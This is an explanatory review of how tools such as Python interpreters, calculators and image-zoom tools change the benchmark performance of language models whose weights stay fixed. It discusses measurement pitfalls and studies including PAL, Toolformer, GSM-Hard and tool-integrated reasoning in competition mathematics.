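# How much tools add to a language model whose weights do not change

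## What it means to give tools to an unchanged model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The result depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model is in use, and on what is in the context window, the limited stretch of tokens the model can take in at once. So, apart from chance in how tokens are picked, a model with unchanged weights will do better on a question only if something different goes into the context window.

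A tool is a program outside the model, such as a calculator, a Python interpreter, a search engine or a chemistry package, that the model can call and whose output it can read. The output goes into the context window, where the model can use a result or a fact that its weights did not supply. How much tools add, and what they leave out of reach, are empirical questions.

How much tools add matters for AI governance because a system's capabilities can keep rising after training stops. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques, including tools, that developers apply after a model's initial training. Most of these improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Any further training a technique needed typically cost less than 1 percent of the original run, so many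 more people can improve a leading model than can build one. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the capability level thought dangerous. However, most of their tool examples involved some retraining, so their figures do not show what a tool adds to a model with fixed weights.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a model is asked how many bolts a warehouse holds if it has 48,317 crates with 2,906 bolts in each. The harness, which is the software around the model, first puts the question into the context window, along with a description of each available tool that gives its name, purpose and required input format. The model then produces tokens, which may spell out a tool call instead of an answer. *Handle tool calls*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a format in which a call consists of an identifier, the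 name of the tool and the input. Here the input would be a line of Python that multiplies the two numbers.

At that point the model stops. It cannot run the line, because it produces only text. The harness reads the call, passes the line to a Python interpreter and gets back 140,409,202. It adds this number to the context, labelled with the call's identifier, and starts the model again on the longer text. The model may now write the answer. If it writes another call instead, the harness repeats these steps. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a loop that runs as long as the model's responses contain calls for the harness to carry out.

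Nothing in the loop changes the weights, but the harness, besides passing messages, controls what stays in the model's context during a long task. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early web-browsing system from OpenAI that began every step with a fresh context, so the model's only record of what it had done was a written summary. Current harness software from Anthropic can also write a summary once token use passes a threshold, so that work can continue past the context window's limit. A with-tools score therefore measures the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out for agents, which are models that work through many tool calls in a row.

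The computing resources available during a test can also affect a model's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a difference of 6 percentage points on one coding test between the set-ups with the most and the least resources. If a model scores 2 or 3 points higher with tools, but the runs with and without tools used different set-ups, the tools may not have caused the difference.

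### Three meanings of "unchanged"

Reports on tools often fail to distinguish three situations. In the first, the model has had no training in using the tool, and the only instructions for calling it are in the prompt. In the second, the developer has trained the model to use tools and then frozen it, and testers run the frozen model with and without them. In the third, a team retrains the model between the two measurements, so the scores with and without tools come from different weights. Retraining spoils the comparison because the new weights may be better at the task even without the tool.

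Of the four systems that began this line of work, only PAL left the model's weights unchanged. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) joined a text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia and trained the generator together with the component that encodes queries. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model further) on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using a text browser, because they reasoned that a model that had seen only ordinary text would not know the format of a valid command. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples in the prompt, the model wrote its reasoning as a Python program, and an interpreter ran it. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model called GPT-J insert tool calls into ordinary text, kept the calls whose results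 made the following words easier to predict, and fine-tuned GPT-J on the resulting text.

Schick and colleagues, however, measured enough versions of the model to separate the effect of the training from that of the tools. On ASDiv, a set of school word problems, plain GPT-J scored 7.5 percent. After further training on the same kind of text without any tool calls, it scored 9.6. Toolformer scored 14.8 with its calls switched off and 40.4 with them on. A before-and-after comparison would attribute all 32.9 points of improvement to the tools, but only 25.6 of those appear when the same weights gain access to them, and the other 7.3 came with the training.

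The error can be much larger than that. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took two models that accept images and text and trained them, by rewarding correct answers, with access to a tool that crops and enlarges part of a picture. Changes in what the tool added accounted for only 30 percent of the movement in accuracy for one model and 22 percent for the other. Most of the improvement appeared even with the tool switched off. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reports the same pattern. During training with a similar tool, accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9 to 83.3 percent on one visual test.

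### Isolating the tool

To measure what tools add, testers have to keep the model's weights the same and remove only its access to the tools. *PRIOR* (2026) uses this method. With tools on, the model can make up to eight calls or answer directly. With tools off, the testers delete the tool descriptions from the prompt but keep the same questions, scoring and sampling settings. They then calculate the difference in accuracy over all 6,431 questions, including those on which the model made no call.

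Differences in prompts can still make it hard to tell how much a tool adds. A model that writes Python reasons in a different form from one that writes English, and the form alone might help. Gao and colleagues tested this by having the model work out the results of its own programs, and it did far worse than with an interpreter.

The no-tools score also depends on how the tool is taken away. Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL, which its developer had already trained on cropping and zooming. It scored 61.2 percent with the tool and 53.0 when the prompt did not mention it. When the prompt described the tool but the harness blocked its use, the score fell to 40.0. The tool therefore adds 8.2 or 21.2 points, depending on the baseline. Ma and colleagues use the smaller figure, which seems right because the larger one counts recovery from an artificial handicap as a benefit of the tool.

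Training a model to rely on tools may also lower its score without them, which would make the tools look more valuable than they are. If an interpreter did all the long multiplication during training, the model may have had little practice at doing it in text, or may break off where a call would normally come. Its no-tools score would then understate what a similar model could manage with different training. This does not seem to happen in every case. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) tested two models on school arithmetic without tools, before and after training in tool use. One model's score went from 91.6 to 91.4 percent, and the other's from 85.3 to 85.6. Ma and colleagues repeated their training with no tool available and got almost the same no-tools scores. But both results concern particular training methods, and developers of commercial models seldom publish comparable tests.

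By contrast, a model that has only a prompt to go on may score poorly with a tool more because it is unfamiliar with the tool than because the tool is limited. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a small model, with little training in using Python, that received an interpreter for a competition problem and followed a long, wrong path with it.

### Gain, ceiling and repeated attempts

The gain is the with-tools score minus the no-tools score, on the same test. It does not say how much was left to gain, which is the purpose of a second measure:

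share of the gap closed = gain ÷ (ceiling − no-tools score)

The share of the gap that a tool closes can depend heavily on the ceiling chosen. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right without tools and 80 with them. If the ceiling is a perfect score, the tool has closed 20 of 40 points, or half the gap. If the ceiling is a human expert average of 90, the same gain closes 20 of 30 points, or two thirds. If 15 of the questions have faulty answer keys, so that a sound solver could expect at most 85, it closes 20 of 25 points, or four fifths. A ceiling can also be measured by giving the model what the tool is meant to provide. Schick and colleagues did this for their translation tool by testing plain GPT-J with both passage and question already in English.

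A gain of 20 points may also hide losses, as when a tool corrects 25 answers out of 100 but makes 5 others wrong. Ma and colleagues count these gains and losses separately. They also separate questions on which the model called the tool from those on which the tool's description was only in the prompt. Sometimes the losses exceed the gains. Qwen2.5-VL, an older model not trained to crop and zoom, fell from 48.4 percent to 42.2 percent when it was given the tool. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a study of agents that operate a desktop computer, the same set of tools raised the score of a model that reasons at length before acting and lowered the score of one that does not.

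A shrinking gain is not always a bad sign, either. In *Tool-to-Self* (2026), the tool's contribution peaked at 6.4 points during the model's training and then fell to 3.6, probably because the model had learned to do part of the tool's work itself.

Because output varies from run to run, testers often allow several attempts. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

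pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 75 percent chance of success, pass@3 is about 98 percent. The chance that all three attempts succeed, which Anthropic recommends as the measure where consistency matters, is only 42 percent. For a whole test, pass@k is an average over problems, so it depends on how success rates vary among them. If pass@1 is 50 percent because every problem is solved on half of attempts, pass@10 is 99.9 percent. If it is 50 percent because half the problems are always solved and the rest never are, pass@10 is also 50 percent. A fair test of a tool needs the same k with and without it, since extra attempts alone can raise a score.

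### What the model may lack

Whether a tool helps depends on why the model was failing. Six kinds of gap are worth keeping apart.

| Kind of gap | What is missing | What a tool can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Exact execution | Reliable calculation, once the problem is set up | A calculator or an interpreter |
| Missing information | A fact that the model cannot recall from its weights | A search engine or a document store |
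| Specialist computation or perception | A simulation, a chemical property, a small detail in an image | Scientific software, image tools |
| Keeping track of state | A dependable record of where a long procedure has got to | Variables in a running program |
| Formulation | The right calculation, search or plan for the problem as stated | Feedback at most, such as an error message |
| Judgement or argument | A sound weighing of evidence, or reasoning that holds at every step | Material to work on |

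When a model loses track of state, it can look as though it lacks information. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, built a logical puzzle in which the prompt contains everything needed for the next step. Models working in text alone failed more often as the number of earlier steps grew, while models that could write and run code did not show the same collapse. In perception tasks, though, a model can actually lack information. *Tool-to-Self* distinguishes questions whose evidence survives when a model converts an image into its internal form from questions whose evidence is lost at that stage. A model can recover a lost detail by looking at the image again more closely, but not by reasoning longer.

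A working tool is not enough if the model sets up the problem incorrectly. If the model adds the crates to the bolts instead of multiplying, the interpreter returns 51,223, which is the correct sum but the wrong answer to the problem. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that running a program does not guarantee that it was the right program, and that extra attempts may not help if the model keeps repeating the same wrong set-up. Their scheme for matching failures to remedies is a hypothesis drawn from the literature, and they stress that one problem usually involves several weaknesses.

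In one setting that Ma and colleagues studied, the zoom tool itself was rarely the reason a model failed. They took 370 image questions that the model failed both before and after training, and still failed with the tool available. In 271 of these, the model never called the tool, and in a sample of 100 of them, 82 clearly warranted a call. In the other 99, the model zoomed in on the wrong region 52 times, and 37 times it zoomed in on the right one but still answered wrongly. The remaining 10 were still too hard to make out after zooming.

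A tool may even make a model's judgement and arguments worse. *From Proof to Program* (2025) compared the written solutions of several models with and without a code interpreter, using another model, GPT-5, to grade the reasoning. With the interpreter, errors in arithmetic and algebra fell, but errors of logic and unjustified assumptions became more common in nearly every model, and fewer solutions were free of error. The exact rates deserve some caution because a language model did the grading, but a test that checks only final answers would have missed the change.

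## Arithmetic in word problems: the Python interpreter and the calculator

School word problems are a convenient first case because they are solved in two separate steps, turning a short story into a calculation and then doing the calculation. An interpreter or a calculator can do the second step, but the model still has to do the first, formulation.

### One problem in words and in code

In one of Gao and colleagues' examples for PAL, a bakery makes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and takes back 6 unsold loaves from a grocery store. The model has to work out how many loaves are left. Using chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning in words before it answers, it added 93 + 39 to get 132 loaves sold, noted that the store had returned 6, and calculated that 200 − 132 − 6 = 62 loaves were left.

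With PAL, the model writes a program instead, which for the bakery problem might read:

```
baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
```

The interpreter returns 74, which is correct. The first solution was wrong because the model subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them. Its arithmetic was correct (200 − 132 − 6 = 62), so a program with the same wrong sign would also have produced 62. Code helps with an error like this only if writing the steps with named quantities makes the model more likely to get the sign right.

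Shortly after PAL appeared, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) released a very similar method, *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They tested it only on mathematical problems and chose the worked examples in the prompt separately for each test. For PAL, Gao and colleagues rewrote the examples from earlier chain-of-thought studies as code, so a better choice of examples could not explain a higher score.

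### Small numbers and large ones

In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran their main comparison on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. On GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school word problems, Codex scored 65.6 percent with chain of thought and 72.0 percent when it wrote programs for a Python interpreter to run. The gain is modest, probably because the arithmetic is easy. About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8.

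Gao and colleagues built GSM-Hard to make the arithmetic harder while keeping the stories the same. It replaces one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. The model's accuracy fell to 23.1 percent with chain of thought, but was still 61.2 percent when it wrote programs.

Large numbers could have hurt chain of thought by making the arithmetic harder or by leading the model to choose the wrong steps. Gao and colleagues compared the model's reasoning on 25 problems in their original and altered forms. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 of them, which suggests that the arithmetic was at fault. One problem asked for the price of a 140-dollar bag after a 5 percent discount. Codex correctly took 95 percent of 140 and got 133. When the price was changed to 3,921,772.0722 dollars, Codex again took 95 percent but got 3,730,654.0682, which is about 5,000 dollars too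 high.

The other nine cases are less clear-cut. In a problem about baskets of food, Codex got a multiplication wrong and also deducted the wrong discount, although it had handled the discount correctly when the numbers were small. So large numbers sometimes disturbed the reasoning too. When Gao and colleagues also put large numbers in the worked examples, the chain-of-thought score rose only from 23.3 to 23.8 percent, so unfamiliarity with such numbers was not the main problem.

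### What the interpreter left undone

On GSM-Hard the interpreter added 38.1 points. If the ceiling is a perfect score, the share of the gap closed is

38.1 ÷ (100 − 23.1) = 49.5 percent

If the ceiling is the 72.0 percent that Codex reached with programs when the numbers were small, it is

38.1 ÷ (72.0 − 23.1) = 77.9 percent

The two figures differ because Codex failed 28 percent of GSM8K problems even with an interpreter and easy numbers. The interpreter did not miscalculate, so apart from any wrong answers in GSM8K itself, Codex must have set these problems up incorrectly or written code that did not work. The second figure better measures how much of the arithmetic gap the tool closed, and the first better measures how much of the whole task it solved. The same distinction matters for medical calculators, where a model has to choose the right formula before any tool can apply it.

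The fall from 72.0 to 61.2 percent still needs explaining. An interpreter multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as single digits, so if Codex had written the same programs for both versions, its score should not have fallen. One possible explanation is that some GSM-Hard items are faulty.

There is some reason to suspect this, because most of the answers in GSM-Hard came from PAL's own programs. For the 71 percent of problems that a program had already solved, Gao and colleagues put the large number into that program and took its output as the new answer. For the rest, they sampled more programs until one solved the original problem, and they worked out the last 50 answers by hand. This method assumes that a program that is right for one set of numbers is right for others, which isn't always true. For example, a program that adds instead of multiplying gets the right total for two bags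 at 2 dollars each, but not for larger numbers. Gao and colleagues checked 25 programs by hand and found no errors, but even if one program in nine were wrong, a sample of 25 would include no wrong ones about 5 percent of the time.

Other GSM-Hard items no longer make sense. One original problem asks how many cars in a bumper-car rink are yellow, given that 12 of the 75 cars are red. In the GSM-Hard version, the rink still has 75 cars, but 9,318,738 of them are red, and the stated relations imply a negative number of yellow cars. A model would presumably get no credit for answering that the problem is impossible.

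Still, wrong answer keys probably explain little of PAL's fall. If one of its programs was wrong, the answer key contains the same mistake, and PAL is marked correct for repeating it. On 71 percent of the problems, Codex could have matched the key by writing its earlier program again with the new number. It scored 61.2 percent overall, so on at least roughly a tenth of the problems it seems to have written a different program once the number was large, perhaps partly because the quantities were absurd. Errors in the key would lower chain of thought's score more, because the key was not built from its answers, so the 38.1-point gain may be slightly too high.

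Other experiments by Gao and colleagues show how much accuracy depends on the way the model writes its program. When they had Codex write each solution as a single line of code, its GSM8K score fell from 72.0 to 47.8 percent. Replacing meaningful variable names with single letters lowered the score from 71.8 to 59.0 percent. Neither change affects the interpreter's arithmetic, so both must have made it harder for the model to write the right program.

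Without the interpreter to run its code, though, Codex scored 23.2 percent, only slightly above the 19.7 percent it scored when answering with no reasoning. A calculator helped less than PAL did. In earlier work, adding one to Codex's written reasoning had raised its GSM8K score by 2.3 points, compared with 6.4 for PAL. These figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that more than half of PAL's gain on easy sums came from writing the solution as a program, and the rest from exact arithmetic.

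Programs can also lower the score of a model that writes code poorly. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, scored 26.5 percent on GSM8K with chain of thought and 8.6 with programs. Its successor, text-davinci-002, scored 46.9 with chain of thought and 65.8 with programs.

On easy sums, repeated attempts can provide much of the interpreter's benefit. When Codex attempted each GSM8K problem 40 times and gave its most common answer, chain of thought reached 78.0 percent and programs 80.4, so the advantage of programs shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4. Voting in this way removes occasional errors, but it would probably help less with seven-digit multiplication, where the right answer may not come up often enough to be the most common.

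### A calculator that lowered the score

Later models make far fewer mistakes with GSM8K's small numbers, so a calculator helps them less and can even lower their scores. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 500 GSM8K problems, each in its original form and in four versions with distracting text, such as sentences about another person selling the same goods. Averaged over the five versions, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 90.7 percent with chain of thought and 76.6 percent with a calculator. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-4B, also did worse with the calculator.

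The figures from Zhang and colleagues do not support their explanation that this is a weakness of tool use when the input is noisy. On the original problems, which have no distracting text, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2 percent with chain of thought and 75.4 percent with the calculator. That gap of 17.8 points is wider than the average gap of 13.2 points on the four distracting versions. Both Qwen models also had a wider gap on the original problems.

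To find where the points went, Zhang and colleagues introduced tool use in three steps:

1. They changed the prompt to the format used for tool calls, but provided no tool. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 90.7 to 86.8 percent.
2. They let the model make calls, but returned a placeholder in place of a result. The score fell to 48.8.
3. They connected a real calculator. The score recovered to 76.6.

The three changes add up to the total loss. All figures in the table are percentage points.

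| Model | Format | Calling protocol | Real execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −4.0 | −37.9 | +27.8 | −14.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | −12.8 | −27.6 | +24.8 | −15.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.6 | −54.2 | +21.4 | −33.4 |

The middle two columns are hard to interpret separately. The tool prompt instructed the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and do none itself. A model that follows this instruction and gets a placeholder back cannot get the result. Some of the loss under "calling protocol" therefore comes from the lack of a calculator, which the next step restores, so it seems safer to combine the two columns. Once the format was in place, adding calls to a working calculator lowered the score by 10.2 points for GPT-4.1-mini, 2.8 for Qwen3-32B and 32.8 for Qwen3-4B. On this reading, the format caused most of Qwen3-32B's loss.

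The prompts also differed, which may matter more than the calculator. The model had to write out its steps before answering when it had no calculator, but had to answer first and then explain briefly when it had one. GPT-4.1-mini averaged only 1.45 calls per problem, and the most common failure in all three models was to stop after too few calculations. This resembles what happened to Codex when it had to put a whole solution on one line. In both cases the arithmetic was exact, but the model had less room to work out what to calculate.

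The models also sometimes failed to make good use of a correct result. In one variant, the calculator returned the right final answer whatever the model typed in, but GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2 percent, lower than it scored without a calculator.

Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the loss without changing the models' weights. They trained a small separate program to detect when a model was about to answer too early, then prompted the model to reason in words and calculate again. On problems held back for testing, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6 to 74.9 percent. It closed only about 5 percent of the gap for GPT-4.1-mini, so missing steps may not explain the loss in every model.

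### Capability overlap

Real execution added between 21 and 28 points in these tests, yet the models did better without the calculator. Zhang and colleagues explain this by capability overlap, which measures how often a tool helps with problems that the model could have solved anyway. They take the problems that a model solved with the real calculator but failed with the placeholder, and calculate

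capability overlap = number of these also solved with chain of thought ÷ total number of these

For GPT-4.1-mini there were 780 such cases among the 2,500 in the test, counting each version of a problem separately. Chain of thought also solved 744 of them, an overlap of 95.4 percent. Only the other 36 needed the calculator. The overlap was 94.0 percent for Qwen3-32B and 89.6 percent for Qwen3-4B. When overlap is this high, a tool can add very little, and even a small harm from using it can lower the score.

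By contrast, Codex solved 61.2 percent of the GSM-Hard problems with programs and 23.1 percent with chain of thought. Chain of thought could therefore have solved at most 38 percent of the problems that the programs solved. This is not quite the same measure, since Gao and colleagues had no placeholder condition, but it shows why an interpreter could help so much on one test and a calculator could do harm on the other.

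Zhang and colleagues' result is therefore fairly narrow. They tested small and mid-sized models, one way of calling a calculator, and sums the models could already do. They did not give the models a Python interpreter or try larger numbers. A tool can do far more in competition mathematics, where code can search through thousands of cases.

### Long multiplication without tools

In 2022, PAL closed a gap in models' ability to do large sums. Recent tests suggest that, for models working unaided, the gap remains when they answer at once and is smaller when they can write out long working.

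Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit up to three digits by four. The models could produce at most ten tokens, so they had no room for working. Accuracy ranged from 25.0 to 60.8 percent. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40 percent of two-digit by two-digit products right, but only 0.8 percent of three-digit by four-digit ones. The wrong answers were often close. Qwen3.5-2B's were off by 1.1 percent on average, which is good enough for an estimate but is marked wrong on a test that requires the exact answer.

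Larger models have the same difficulty with longer numbers. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) tested models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Qwen family. It measured the difficulty of a multiplication by its arithmetic load, which is the total number of digits in the two factors times the number of nonzero digits. For 47 × 36, the load is 4 × 4 = 16. Accuracy fell steeply as the load rose, and was often close to zero at loads above 100. A seven-digit price times a two-digit quantity, which can occur in GSM-Hard, has a load of 81 if neither number contains a zero. The same models read the numbers correctly more than 99 percent of the time, so the errors came from the calculation.

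The chance of an error rises quickly with the length of a calculation. In a simple model, each digit operation fails independently with probability p, so a calculation with n operations is correct with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 2 percent, a calculation with 10 operations is correct 82 percent of the time, and one with 100 operations only 13 percent of the time.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found a similar pattern in addition. They had leading models of 2025 add pairs of numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Without tools, every model's accuracy dropped well below 100 percent. Many errors occurred in columns whose digits summed to 9 or 10, where the model carried a one when it should not have, or failed to carry one when it should. For several models, mistakes at these columns were roughly independent. Other errors came from lining up the two numbers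 incorrectly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, since it usually wrote a short Python script. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying the result incorrectly. The interpreter could remove almost all the errors because a bare sum does not first have to be formulated from a word problem.

Models can also reduce their errors by writing out the working. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested models on arithmetic with numbers of up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use calculators. Models that did little or no reasoning before answering were excellent at addition but very poor at multiplication. No model working without reasoning scored above 60 percent on multiplication, measured as roughly the share of digits a model gets right before its first error.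 Multiplication scores improved only when models could use many tokens for reasoning. Kreitner and colleagues could not rule out that closed commercial systems, such as GPT-5, used a hidden tool, so they treat those systems' scores as upper bounds.

None of these studies reran GSM-Hard, but the numbers it substitutes have at most seven digits, while Kreitner and colleagues tested numbers with up to 15. If the models worked without a tool, those that reason at length should be able to do much of the arithmetic that Codex got wrong. But Kreitner and colleagues found that models needed between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single hard calculation. Newer models may need fewer, but at that rate a word problem with four such steps would take 20,000 to 120,000 tokens, while a program would need four short lines.

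## Competition mathematics: code as part of the reasoning

The route to a solution is less obvious in competition mathematics than in school word problems, and there are often more cases to check, so a model can use code to look for possible solutions as well as to calculate them. In tool-integrated reasoning, the model reasons in words, runs some code, reads the output and carries on, sometimes dozens of times before it answers, whereas with PAL it writes one program for the whole problem.

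### Searching, testing and calculating

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) identifies three recurring uses of code in solutions by a model with a Python interpreter: reducing a problem to a search, testing a conjecture, and handing a long calculation to the interpreter.

One problem that the model turned into a search concerns a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of length b, where a and b differ. Its corners all lie on a circle of radius a + b. For how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, can such a polygon exist? The model began in words. Each side takes up an angle at the centre of the circle, and the angles must add up to a full turn. If x stands for a/(a + b), this condition becomes

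m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

The equation has no neat general solution, but a program can test all 10,000 pairs. For each pair, it checks whether the left side minus π changes sign as x goes from 0 to 1, leaving out x = 1/2, where a and b would be equal. In condensed form:

```
from math import asin, pi

def f(m, n, x):
    return m*asin(x/2) + n*asin((1-x)/2) - pi

count = 0
for m in range(1, 101):
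    for n in range(1, 101):
        if (f(m, n, 0.0001) * f(m, n, 0.4999) < 0 or
            f(m, n, 0.5001) * f(m, n, 0.9999) < 0):
            count += 1
print(count)
```

The program printed 940, and the model gave that as its answer. The model would have had to evaluate the expression tens of thousands of times to do the same search in words.

Lin and Xu present this as a success, but the equation covers only polygons that contain the centre of the circle. A triangle with sides of 1, 1 and about 1.97 fits on a circle of radius 2.97 with the centre outside the triangle, so the pair (1, 2) should count too. The program misses ten such pairs, so the answer to the problem as worded would be 950. Running the code could not have revealed the error, because the search ran correctly and the error was in how the problem had been formulated.

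In another problem, the model had to find the largest number λ for which a certain property holds for any four positive numbers. It got √3 from the simplest case, with all four numbers equal to 1, then used Python to solve the equation for a few other cases. These all allowed a larger value, so √3 seemed to be the answer. The code helped the model settle on this answer but did not justify it, and the algebra the model offered as proof overlooked negative values. In the third and most familiar use, the model planned the solution to a geometry problem in words and left a long chain of coordinate calculations to Python.

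Models may use code less for exact calculation than for exploration, such as working out small cases to spot a pattern or searching through arrangements. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that exploration was more common when they had another language model label what the code was for in problems that their own model, TRICE-30B, had solved.

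A program written only at the end may repeat an earlier mistake. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-Thinking worked on a counting problem entirely in words and reached 75.625, although a count must be a whole number. It then wrote one program containing the same faulty assumptions. The program rounded down, and the model answered 75. TRICE-30B, which had learned to run code between steps of reasoning, checked the parts as it went and got the correct answer, 88.

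Running code earlier does not always lead to more correct answers, though. Lin and Xu trained a version of their model to call Python sooner. It made its first call after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000 and made more than twice as many calls, but its accuracy on a 2025 competition hardly changed.

### Two theorems about what a tool makes possible

Lin and Xu also try to explain why code helps. They start from an earlier theoretical result that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its correct answers, can only change how likely the model is to produce solutions it could already produce. Lin and Xu argue that a tool removes this limit.

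Let p(y|x) be the probability that a model produces the text y in response to the problem x. The model's support is the set of all texts with a probability above zero:

supp(p) = {y : p(y|x) > 0}

This is too generous to be of much practical use, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. The empirical support includes only texts that reach a chosen threshold ε:

supp_ε(p) = {y : p(y|x) ≥ ε}

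If ε is 1 percent, for example, the empirical support contains every text that the model produces at least once per 100 attempts on average.

To show that a tool can enlarge this set, Lin and Xu use a random oracle. This is an imaginary black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input, and returns the same string if the input comes up again. Suppose a solution y* has to include the oracle's output for some input. A model that can call the oracle simply gets the string. The same model without the oracle has to guess all m bits, and nothing in the problem makes one guess better than another, so it succeeds with probability 2^−m. If p is the distribution with the tool and q the one without it, then

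q(y*|x) = p(y*|x) · 2^−m

Suppose m is 20 and the model with the tool produces y* half the time. Without the tool, it would produce y* about once in 2.1 million attempts. If ε is 1 percent, y* is in the empirical support only when the model has the tool. Lin and Xu add that a model with a tool can always choose not to use it, so it should still be able to produce everything it could without one.

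Most mathematics, however, is unlike a random oracle. A model without Python could in principle multiply two long numbers or search a list by writing out the steps, because the steps are known. Lin and Xu therefore add an argument about length. They group solutions by algorithm and call each group a strategy. A strategy is in a model's feasible support under a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance of carrying it out within that budget, which covers the problem, the model's own text and everything exchanged with the tool.

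Their main example is a loop over ten million numbers:

```
for i in range(10_000_000):
    check(i)
```

This takes a few dozen tokens, however large the number in the brackets. A model that did the checks in words would need at least one token for each number, or ten million tokens, about 600 times the 16,384 that Lin and Xu allowed per response in their experiments. More generally, the theorem shows that if the length of a strategy in words grows with the size of the problem, then for any token budget there is a problem size at which the strategy is feasible only with the tool.

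### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems show that something becomes reachable, but not how many real problems this affects or how often a model will solve them. In the second, the problem's size has to be chosen after the budget, as it is in Lin and Xu's proof, although their wording suggests that one size works for every budget. If the loop covered only 1,000 numbers and each check took ten tokens, a model could work through it in words within the limit Lin and Xu used.

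The second theorem is also about strategies, and a problem may have more than one. A program could count the multiples of 7 up to ten million by testing every number, but a single division gives the same answer, 1,428,571. Competition problems are meant for people without computers, so nearly all of them should have a solution short enough to write by hand. Code may let a model solve a problem without finding the short solution, but the theorem does not show that the model could not have solved it without code.

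The random-oracle argument depends on the model making the right call reasonably often. If p(y*|x) is tiny because the model rarely makes that call, the tool makes little practical difference. Cheng and colleagues gave Python to two Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, and tested them on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems. The models almost never used Python, yet the larger one's score fell from 66.0 to 58.0 percent and the smaller one's from 54.3 to 50.3 percent. A third model, which does not reason at length first, averaged 1.38 calls per problem, and its score fell from 51.3 to 39.5 percent.

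These losses also weaken the claim that a model can always ignore its tool. It could in principle write the same solutions as before, but a different prompt may make them less likely, and some could drop below the threshold ε. For the first two models, the change of prompt probably caused most of the loss, since they made hardly any calls that could have gone wrong. The calculator results on school problems showed a similar effect.

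A correct tool result does not help if the model ignores it. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. Python correctly returned 17, but the model kept the answer of 18 it had reached by its own reasoning. In tests of four models on four problem sets, errors of this kind made up at least 15 percent of each model's wrong answers on each set. A language model classified the errors, so the exact share is uncertain.

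Xu and colleagues reduced such errors without changing any weights. They measured how confident a model was in the code it had written, then told it either to accept the output or to reconsider its reasoning. Average scores rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points across eight models, so the models had been missing at least part of the benefit the interpreter could provide.

### The Qwen3-8B experiment

Lin and Xu tested their theory on Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights. They used the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems a year. They also used 512 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, chosen from the hardest ones with answers that a program could mark reliably. The model attempted each problem up to 256 times. Scores are percentages.

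| Test | Attempts allowed | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 63.3 | 78.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 51.8 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH, 512 hard problems | 1 | 35.9 | 51.3 |
| Omni-MATH, 512 hard problems | 256 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

If Python had only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, the scores with and without it should have converged as the number of attempts grew. They did move closer on AIME, where the remaining gap at 256 attempts was two problems in 2024 and three in 2025. AIME scores at 256 attempts also call for some caution, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23 percent of the time.

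The Omni-MATH result is stronger. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved about 350 problems without Python and about 420 with it. It solved 15.4 percent of the full set only with Python, and 1.8 percent, or about nine problems, only without it.

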